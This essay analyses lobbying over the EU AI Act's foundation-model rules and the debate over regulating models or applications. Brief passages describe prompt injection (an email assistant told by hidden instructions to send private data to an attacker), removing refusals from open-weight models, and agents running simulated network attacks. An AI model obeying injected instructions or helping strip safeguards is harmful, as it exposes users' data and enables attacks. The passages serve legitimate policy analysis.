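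The American companies also had far more people and money in Brussels. Meta spends at least €9 million a year on lobbying there and Microsoft at least €7 million, according to EU register data in *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024). Only a public-relations agency and the chemical industry's association spend more than Meta. These budgets cover lobbying on all subjects, including AI, privacy and competition law. More than 70% of Meta's Brussels lobbyists had once worked for an EU institution or a member state's authorities.

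Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, 225 of them before the June vote. Two thirds were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The busiest month was March, when the Parliament was discussing the high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four meetings that month. In the autumn, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials, 84 of them with industry. The group later put the industry share for the whole year at 78%. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, two fewer than all civil society organizations combined.

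Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, described some of these conversations. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that the company was doing all it could to keep AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". Staff from Microsoft's ethics team wanted commitments to be voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, but he soon took this back.

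After the Parliament's vote, the companies sent the member states detailed proposals, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when used for high-risk purposes. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach to the Council's, but wanted to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. Both companies asked the member states to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

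Meta sent the most elaborate document, which ran to 134 pages and copied the negotiators' format, with one column each for the Commission's, the Council's and the Parliament's text. In the fourth column, where the negotiators put the agreed wording, Meta put its own suggestions, with reasons for changing dozens of articles and sub-articles. It argued that the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright, and it opposed the duty to report a model's environmental impact. Some of the duties it tried to remove would mostly have meant paperwork. Meta may have wanted to say less about its training data, since it was facing lawsuits over copyright, as were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is at least as plausible as a wish to avoid compliance costs, which seems an unlikely motive for a company with Meta's income.

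The United States government also sought to influence the Act, circulating a non-paper (an unofficial position document) with suggested edits in August 2023. One suggestion was that the experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Two tiers, and the objections to them

The Council, the Parliament and the Commission had started their closed negotiations, the trilogue, in June. By October they were discussing a compromise that would divide foundation models into tiers. All developers would have had to show that they followed copyright law and let rightsholders opt out of training. The developers of "very capable" models would also have needed regular checks by outside experts, audits and a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten developers would fall into the upper tier, including Google, Microsoft,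 OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

News of the plan became public on 17 October. Microsoft had already sent governments an updated position paper, dated 13 October, arguing for rules on only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the upper tier and compared the plan to inspecting how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing the car.

Mensch also objected, writing on social media that a two-tier system would discourage innovative newcomers (Fortune, 2024). Cost alone doesn't easily explain his objection, because the upper tier would at first have burdened only Mistral's larger competitors. He may have expected Mistral to reach that tier before long, or thought that even the lower tier's requirements were too much for a company with about twenty employees. He may also have opposed regulating models in principle. By this point Microsoft, which had far more to lose from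 an upper tier, was asking for less than Mistral.

Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi as saying that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied. That overlap does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to lobby, and its founders had signed the open letter within about two months of starting the company.

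### The talks break down

France had for some time considered the duties the Parliament proposed too strict, and over the autumn Germany moved towards the French position. At the end of October, French, German and Italian officials met people from the technology industry to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", and stressed that the Act should regulate according to risk.

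On 10 November the three governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models, including the tiers, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. The dispute threatened the whole Act, including the parts on high-risk uses, where the two sides had made progress. If they failed to agree before the June 2024 European elections, a new Parliament would have to take up the bill.

Later in November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a non-paper. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology as such, because the risks lie in the applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card explaining how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. A public body could help write guidelines for the cards and check that developers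 followed them. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers kept breaking the code.

The three governments did not fully adopt Aleph Alpha's argument, since a compulsory model card is still a model-level rule. They kept a light form of the documentation in Article 28b but dropped its binding duties to assess risks, examine training data, test the model and register it. Without sanctions, a developer that published a useless card, or none, would at first have lost only some of its reputation.

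The non-paper is close to what the two start-ups wanted, so their lobbying probably had some effect, particularly in Germany, where Aleph Alpha had put the same principle to the government in writing. It's harder to say how much, because Microsoft and OpenAI had been making the argument for longer, and Italy signed although neither start-up was Italian. France and Germany also wanted AI companies of their own, and might have protected them without being asked.

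Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that this would work. He thought Europe was far more likely to end up with European applications built on American models. If he was right, moving the law's duties from models to applications would have shifted them from American companies to European ones.

The Parliament still insisted on binding rules for foundation models. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the University of Amsterdam wanted further requirements, including a compulsory assessment of effects on human rights and guaranteed access to data for researchers. The negotiators were due to meet again on 6 December.

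## The case for regulating applications, and the replies

In mid-November 2023, days after the Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks, Mensch publicly argued against regulating foundation models. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the central passage on his blog. Mensch called a foundation model the engine behind some applications and said that nobody can regulate "an engine devoid of usage". He argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, but governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than regulating C. He described language models as a more abstract way of programming computers and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified a different legal approach.

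Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the same case in a written statement to a US Senate forum and in essays against California's SB 1047. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued part of that case more carefully in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

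The full argument has four premises:

- Harm arises when somebody uses a model, so the law should deal with uses.
- A model is a general tool, like a programming language or an electric motor, and its maker can't answer for everything people do with it.
- Nobody can judge how risky a model is without knowing the context in which it will work.
- If the law makes application builders responsible for their products, they will insist on safe models, and developers will have to supply them.

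Without the claim about customers, application-level rules could leave a faulty model unrepaired even if everything else in the argument is right.

### Motors, hammers and programming languages

Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, Ng argues, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. In his Senate statement, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he used the same comparison to argue against compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon, and a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one. Google (2023) had already told EU negotiators that tiers based on size, number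 of users, computation or data would fail to identify risk.

This is a good argument against unlimited liability for what strangers do with a model, but a poor one against testing and documentation, because lawmakers already regulate some general-purpose goods before anyone chooses a use for them. The EU sets minimum efficiency standards for most electric motors, whatever machine they end up in. It also bars members of the public from buying concentrated hydrogen peroxide without a licence. The chemical has many harmless uses, but people can make explosives from it.

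In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, answered a related comparison with hammers by arguing that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage even when it falls into the wrong hands. It also rejected the claim that models aren't products, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access.

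Mensch's comparison with C has a different weakness. A C compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, can't teach a person how to write malware, but a language model may. After Mistral released its first model in autumn 2023, people found that it gave detailed bomb-making instructions, which Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to give, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Mensch told a conference that this "was not a mistake". He thought the safest method was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. Application makers would be responsible for those instructions, using tools from companies like Mistral. But when a person downloads the model and uses it directly, there is no application maker to give them.

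The models Mensch described to a French inquiry in 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, when a defender of his could reply that bomb recipes were on the internet anyway. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reported him saying that modern models could orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He added that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. He was urging the French army not to let Mythos scan its code, so he had a commercial reason to rate Mistral's models highly. Even so, his description would not fit the programming language C, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that nothing in a model's behaviour justifies new rules.

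### What a developer can learn without the context

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but it may look like any other email, such as a notice of an urgent deadline at work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harmful part is the web page or the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

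They find the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They also find it in disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore help a propagandist. They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

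Some supporters of model-level rules accept much of this. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors that include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, acknowledge that harm may depend "almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". They want rules for the most capable models anyway, because of three problems:

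- **Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.** Some skills improve suddenly as models grow, and developers can't test for everything. Users discover more after release, through new ways of prompting, further training, or tools such as search engines.
- **Safeguards on a released model are unreliable.** Users keep finding prompts that get around them.
- **Models spread quickly.** Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training a Llama model on the outputs of an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

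A law for hospitals, banks and power stations will miss some of the worst cases, because criminals and hostile governments don't belong to a regulated sector.

Ng draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he asks how a team could certify, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms its model might cause when leading researchers don't know. His objection to certification is fair, but it doesn't apply to a duty to run specified tests and report the results, because a developer can do that without predicting harms.

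The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Whether a particular email is phishing depends on context, but a developer can find out whether a model can break into a computer network by letting it try on a dummy one. Narayanan and Kapoor want tests of this kind, as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer that discovers an offensive ability it can't remove has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, and so is better off not looking. This is an argument for independent testing of models, which the three governments had left out of their non-paper.

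Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that safety is a property of applications, not models, but their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, on his blog Jural Networks, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. This seems right, and it means a general rule about where to regulate won't settle many questions.

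### Whether customers would demand safe models

In an interview with the investment firm Redpoint, Mensch said that rules on applications would put "second order pressure" on model developers, according to an automated summary by TubeGraph. Regulators would press application makers to prove that their products work safely, and those makers would then look for models that they can easily control and check. He thought direct rules on the technology would favour large companies, which can afford enough lawyers to influence regulators.

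In the hiring example, the builder might ask three developers how their models rate men and women with the same qualifications, and buy from the one with the best evidence. This works only if the builder can tell a good model from a bad one, has a real choice of suppliers and loses money when the model fails.

A large bank could probably manage this, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, said that its members could not. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it went through the draft Act's duties for high-risk systems and explained why. A small company that uses someone else's model through an API has no access to the training data, can't write full technical documentation and can't make the underlying model accurate or robust. It also can't guarantee that the developer managed risk and quality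 properly, so it has to depend on the developer's good faith. Mensch expected customers' demands to discipline developers. Many of those customers are small companies like these, so their testimony is strong evidence that his mechanism wouldn't work.

Customers can't repair every fault, either. The Future of Life Institute argued that bias in the original training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever the product's maker does. It also called foundation models a single point of failure, because a flaw in one can spread to every product built on it. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that fixing an error once at the source is better than fixing it in a thousand deployments. He concluded that the law should put the duty on the developer as the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

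Hacker's argument depends on how many products share the fault. Suppose that a developer would have to spend €2 million to remove a flaw, while each builder could work around it for €20,000. The costs are equal at 100 builders:

€2,000,000 / €20,000 = 100

If the flaw affects 1,000 products, the workarounds cost €20 million in total, and the developer should clearly fix it. If it affects only 30 makers of hiring tools, they can work around it for €600,000. The case for model-level rules is therefore much stronger for a security hole that affects everyone than for a fault that matters in one trade, at least if the builders notice the fault and can work around it.

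Two groups of experts wrote to governments in the last week of November 2023. Atomium-EISMD's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) told Macron, Scholz and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that their governments' support for self-regulation was misguided. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported the signatories' warning that companies might put profits ahead of public safety. Two days later, another group told the German government that people would regard an Act without foundation models as a "historic failure". Jascha Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quoted that letter and argued that the non-paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller businesses.

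Industry associations responded to the complaint that customers can't see inside a model by proposing that companies share information. DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) called for a formal duty to do so along the chain. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) also favoured sharing information, but wanted companies to divide the responsibilities among themselves. A formal duty would solve part of the problem, but if it binds the developer regardless of what the customer is building, it is itself a light model-level rule. Leaving the division to the companies raises the question of bargaining power again, since a start-up with ten employees will usually have to accept a large developer's terms.

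In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small companies that would have to build on these models, proposed regulating applications according to risk and adding rules only for models that dominate the market. It suggested identifying dominant models by computation, end users and business users. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would almost certainly have been exempt in 2023, so this compromise offered a way to protect small European developers without giving up model-level rules.

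### A biased hiring tool and a downloaded model

Two hypothetical cases show what each kind of rule can cover. In one, a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. In the other, a ransomware group downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software. The group then locks the hospital's records and demands money.

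The table assumes that a country has only one of the two kinds of rule. The model-level duties broadly follow the Parliament's 2023 draft.

| Case and party | Application-level rules only | Model-level rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: model developer | No direct duty, but the builder may demand help by contract | Examines training data for bias and documents the model's limits |
| Hiring: tool builder | Tests the tool and corrects it | No duty |
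| Hiring: employer | Oversees the tool and informs applicants | No duty |
| Attack: model developer | No duty | Tests the model and reduces risks before release |
| Attack: ransomware group | Criminal law only | Criminal law only |
| Attack: hospital and its software suppliers | Security duties, if the rules for their sector include them | No duty |

The builder of the hiring tool can detect the bias without seeing the training data. It can submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and count how often the tool ranks the man higher. If it does so in 620 pairs, the tool favours men. Removing names may help, although other details, such as a career break, can still indicate an applicant's sex. If the builder can't correct the bias, it needs a better model or the developer's help.

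Model-level rules alone would do worse. If the builder introduced the bias by tuning the tool on an employer's old records, no one would have a duty to look for it. An applicant would also have no right to learn that software had ranked her.

The position is almost reversed for the cyberattack. Application-level rules can cover a hosted chatbot. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, gave the example of a law that would apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4, the model behind it. But the ransomware group doesn't need a chatbot, because it runs the model directly on its own machines. It sells no product and has no customers who could demand a safer one.

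The advocates answer that regulators should protect the hospital, an argument that goes back to Mensch's remark about strengthening networks. A regulator can require the hospital to install updates, keep backups and separate its medical devices from its email. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. But there are many hospitals, and some will be slow to install updates.

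A model-level rule gives the regulator one chance to act before the weights are public. If tests show that the model can carry out serious attacks, the developer can offer it only through an API, or give defenders access first. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has released a fix. Hacker went much further, suggesting a ban on the full open release of models above roughly 10^23 FLOP until researchers know how to build in lasting safeguards. That threshold is low enough to have covered the 30-billion-parameter model in the hiring example, and the ban would have removed most of the benefits of open models along with the risk.

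How much a delay helps depends on what else the group could download. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger a release adds its "marginal risk". In 2024 they judged it low for open models that find software vulnerabilities. Models have improved so much since then that the judgment needs redoing for each new release. If Mensch is right that several companies' models can now find the same flaws, withholding one model achieves less. Withholding achieves more when a developer is the first to reach a new level of ability, because nobody can download an equivalent yet.

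The advocates are mostly right about hiring discrimination and medical errors. The harm depends on the use, and a regulator needs rules for the people who build and run the product. They are also right about phishing and disinformation, where the model's output is often indistinguishable from harmless text. But they rely too heavily on customers to deal with faults that many products share, since those customers can't see or repair them. They also have no good answer for a model that gives criminals a serious new ability, other than strengthening every possible target.

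### Agents that act on their own

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network on its own.

Agents undermine part of the argument from context, because it is no longer generally true that the model lacks the information needed to recognize misuse. A model that only writes an email can't determine where the link leads. An agent that builds the fake login page, sends the email and uses the stolen password has information about the whole crime, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. An attacker can still get around this by dividing the work among several agents or by removing the refusals from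 an open-weight model.

The idea that harm arises in use is also harder to apply when the user has asked for nothing harmful. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a message with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to an attacker. The application's builder can reduce the risk by making the assistant ask for permission before it sends anything. The model's developer can train it to distinguish the user's instructions from text in incoming messages. Neither measure is reliable enough on its own.

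Application-level rules are also difficult to apply to agents, because the rules depend on a product's purpose. An office agent might book a flight in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon. Bruegel's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that product-safety assessment works reasonably well for AI with a single purpose and less well for models that people can adapt to almost any purpose. Responsibility is also harder to assign. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, whereas many companies now combine several models and services in one product, and some models build on the outputs of others. This complicates both application rules and model rules, because a regulator may struggle to determine which model caused a failure and who counts as the builder.

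### Regulating the company instead of the model

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third option in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argued that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, and that the rules could be triggered by a company's spending on AI research and development instead of the computation used to train one model. California's SB 53, which became law that September, combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

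Ng had suggested something similar for applications. In his Senate statement, he pointed out that American workplace-safety rules are stricter for large employers than for small ones, and asked for more transparency from organizations that reach many users. A company with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and can better afford to comply. But a rule based on the number of users would miss a developer with few customers and a very dangerous model.

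A company-level rule can cover conduct that has little to do with any single release. A regulator could examine how a developer protects its weights from theft, whether its staff can report dangers safely, and what its agents do inside the company before customers get access to them. An application-level rule hardly applies to an agent that only helps its developer's own researchers, and a model-level rule that takes effect when the model goes on sale starts too late to cover that internal use. A company-level rule also avoids some problems with compute thresholds, because a company can't escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one.

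A rule that applied only to companies above a certain level of research spending would have suited Mistral in 2023 better than the Parliament's draft did. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would have exempted the company then but would cover it now.

Covering the maker of the hiring tool would still require an application-level rule, because the maker is usually far too small for a company-level one. A start-up that spends a few million euros distilling a larger company's model and then publishes the weights is also too small, and a ransomware group could download those weights as easily as any others.

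## The December 2023 compromise and whom it covered

The negotiators met again on 6 December 2023 and reached a deal by the night of the 8th, after 36 hours of negotiation by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The group wrote that the details remained unclear for weeks. The Parliament got binding rules for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to prevent with their non-paper. In exchange, it accepted that most of the duties in its Article 28b would either apply only to the most powerful models or be dropped. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and it became Regulation 2024/1689 that summer. The duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025.

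### What the two tiers require

The basic duties under Article 53 are to keep a technical file, provide information for builders, have a copyright policy and write a training summary. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, developers show the technical file to the authorities only if they ask. The copyright policy must include a way to detect when rightsholders have opted out of having their work used, and the summary follows a Commission template. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

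None of this requires the developer to change the model. In the hiring example, the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model could complete all its paperwork without checking whether the model rates women below equally qualified men. The Act's rules for high-risk uses require the builder of the hiring tool to check that.

Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security measures for systemic-risk models. The Act defines systemic risk fairly narrowly. The risk has to come from the abilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A fault that matters only to makers of hiring tools probably wouldn't count.

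Article 51 puts a model in this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold after a warning from a panel of scientists.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. Article 52 lets the developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the developer has to prove this. If the Commission placed the model in the tier by its own decision, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier.

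The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies then made such models. The threshold therefore works as a rough test of ability to pay, which the Parliament's June draft had lacked. Only companies that have already spent tens of millions on one training run have to fund evaluations, so start-ups below the threshold are exempt from them.

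The exemption for open-source models does not apply above the same threshold. It helps small developers that give their models away, but not large ones such as Meta. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold. Meta would have had the full set of duties for a model of that size even under the most permissive licence.

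Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with €30 million in annual sales could in theory be fined half that amount. Meta's maximum is about $7 billion based on its advertising income alone, so even a company that can easily afford to comply has a reason to do so. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and hear the developer first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

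### From the June draft to the final Act

The table compares the Parliament's position, the three governments' non-paper and the law. "Upper tier" means systemic-risk models.

| Duty on the developer | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | Model card | All models, except open-source ones below the upper tier |
| Information for builders | All models | Model card | All models, with the same exception |
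| Assess and reduce risks | All models | None | Upper tier |
| Test the model | All models | None | Upper tier |
| Examine training data for suitability and bias | All models | None | None, but the technical file must describe the data |
| Energy | Measure and limit use | None | Record use in the technical file |
| Quality management system | All models | None | None |
| Registration | All models, in an EU database | None | Upper tier, by notifying the Commission |
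| Summary of training content | Generative models, copyrighted material only | None | All models, all content |
| Copyright policy | None | None | All models |
| Report serious incidents | None | None | Upper tier |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Mistral and Aleph Alpha gained most from the changes to the rules on risk, testing, data and quality management. The June draft would have applied requirements in all four areas to a start-up's first small model. Under the final Act, a developer whose model is below the threshold mainly has to write documentation, and less of it if the model is open-source.

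Both companies had argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than models, but the Act regulates both. The three governments had proposed model cards without sanctions, but the Act makes documentation compulsory and enforces it with fines. They and Mensch had also rejected tiers, but the Act has two. Lawmakers did move one duty in the direction Aleph Alpha wanted. The Parliament had wanted developers of generative models to disclose that AI had produced the content, but Article 50 instead requires providers of AI systems to mark it.

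The companies did worse on copyright than under the June draft. Google and Microsoft had asked governments to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. The final Act extends that duty to all training content and adds the copyright policy requirement, and the open-source exemption covers neither. This matters to Mistral, which is unusually secretive about data for a company that publishes its models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, gives Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The report quotes a company statement that Mistral does not "communicate on our training datasets".

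Mensch said in an interview after the deal that the Act shouldn't force him to reveal business secrets, Corporate Europe Observatory reported. The law partly protects such secrets. Authorities must keep the technical file confidential, and the duty to inform developers who build on a model does not override trade secrets. Only the training summary has to be public, and how much it reveals depends on the template.

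### "Perfectly manageable"

Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called the current version "fine" and said a lot of work had significantly improved it "on the finish line".

Mensch's remark is useful evidence about his motives. In November 2023 he had argued that nobody can regulate an engine without regard to its use. If he opposed model-level rules for that reason, he should have disliked the final Act almost as much as the draft, because it still regulates models themselves. His reaction fits better with worry about the cost to his company of 22 people, since the expensive duties now fell on others, though a chief executive who has to live with a law may also just be polite about it. His reaction doesn't show that he expected models to become cheap and interchangeable, because a small company with limited cash would have been relieved either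 way.

Andrulis's remark comes closer to claiming credit, but he did not say whose work he meant. It could have been Aleph Alpha's, the German government's or the trade associations'.

President Macron was less pleased, and within days of the deal he warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. His criticism suggests that France wanted more than it got, even if Mistral, the start-up it was defending, could accept the result.

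### Microsoft's €15 million

In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million, and Mistral agreed to train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Bertuzzi reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, and some people who had worked on the law began to wonder whom Mistral had been lobbying for.

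Green members of the European Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. Separately, the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law. Britain's competition authority also examined the partnership and decided in May 2024 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral. That finding counts somewhat against the Greens' suspicion, but it concerned control, and one company can lobby for another without being controlled by it.

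Microsoft's investment was small, adding about 4% to the €385 million Mistral had raised from other investors in December 2023. Access to Microsoft's servers and customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the money.

The two companies had also asked for different things. In its October position paper, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, while Mensch objected to tiers and the French government tried to block binding rules altogether. If Mistral was acting as a front for Microsoft, it was arguing against Microsoft's stated position. Microsoft may still have been happy with no rules at all and left Mistral to ask for that. The final Act is closer to Microsoft's paper than to anything Mistral had asked for, but the negotiators had been working on tiers before Microsoft sent the October version of its paper to governments.

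The partnership with Microsoft damaged the political case for sparing Mistral, whatever part Microsoft played in the lobbying. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had told governments that a strict law would make a "sovereign" European AI industry impossible. A few weeks after the compromise, Mistral was relying on an American company for servers and distribution. A government may still prefer a French developer on American servers to no French developer, but that is a weaker argument than the one the companies made to politicians in 2023.

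### How far the two start-ups caused the result

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". The sequence of events partly supports this. Aleph Alpha asked the German government to regulate applications only, Germany moved towards the French position, and the two governments, with Italy, then blocked the talks until the Parliament gave way on most of its list.

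However, the largest concession came before the blockade. By October 2023 the negotiators were already discussing a plan that kept copyright duties for everyone and put the heavy duties on "very capable" models only. The November blockade can at most explain the differences between that plan and the final Act:

- **Outside checks.** The October plan required regular checks by outside experts, as well as audits. Article 55 requires evaluations but lets the developer carry them out itself.
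- **The size of the upper tier.** The Future Society had expected the October plan to cover about ten developers. The European Commission counted a "handful" in 2024.
- **Open-source models.** The exemption below the upper tier does not appear in accounts of the October plan.

Each of these may have had other causes. Microsoft had asked governments in the summer to remove the references to independent experts, and the United States had suggested weakening them. In July, the code-hosting company GitHub and the model hub Hugging Face had publicly asked for lighter rules on open source. Aleph Alpha kept its main models closed at the time and had little to gain from the open-source exemption, so if either start-up deserves credit for it, Mistral does.

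The June 2024 elections also pushed both sides towards a compromise. The Parliament's negotiators risked losing the whole Act over one chapter, and the governments risked being blamed for that. A middle course between rules for all models and rules for none was therefore an obvious solution, and the October plan already contained one.

The start-ups therefore probably had limited influence. France and Germany wanted national AI companies anyway, and American firms had been making the same argument for longer and with far more lobbyists. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave the governments a better public reason to object, because a French company with 22 employees is much easier to defend than Microsoft. Without them, France and Germany would have found it harder to block the talks, and the lower tier might have kept one or two more duties, but the Act would most likely still have had two tiers.

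### Mistral's own models and the threshold

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only AI system in the world above the threshold, but Epoch AI's later estimates contradict this. Epoch AI put Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced on the day the final talks began and released in February 2024, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral Large, which Mistral launched alongside its Microsoft partnership, at 1.1 × 10^25. If the estimate for Mistral Large is right, Mistral had a model in the upper tier less than three months after the deal, before the Parliament had voted. That would help explain why Mensch had opposed tiers that seemed to concern only his larger competitors.

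The estimate is rough, though. Epoch AI based it on the reported training cost and a French cloud company's chip prices, and an error of 10% would put the model below the threshold. For Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based partly on the model's test scores. Estimates from test scores alone are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put this model just under the threshold too. Epoch AI labels both figures low-precision. Its mid-2025 list of 33 models above the threshold includes none by Aleph Alpha.

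The Act imposed no immediate duty on the developers of these two early models, because Article 111 gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is the company's first large model to come fully under the rules. It's a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to the model directory LLM Stats, Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and it uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time. The rule of thumb for training computation works for such models if P counts only the parameters in use. Large 3 would then cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens:

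10^25 / (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens

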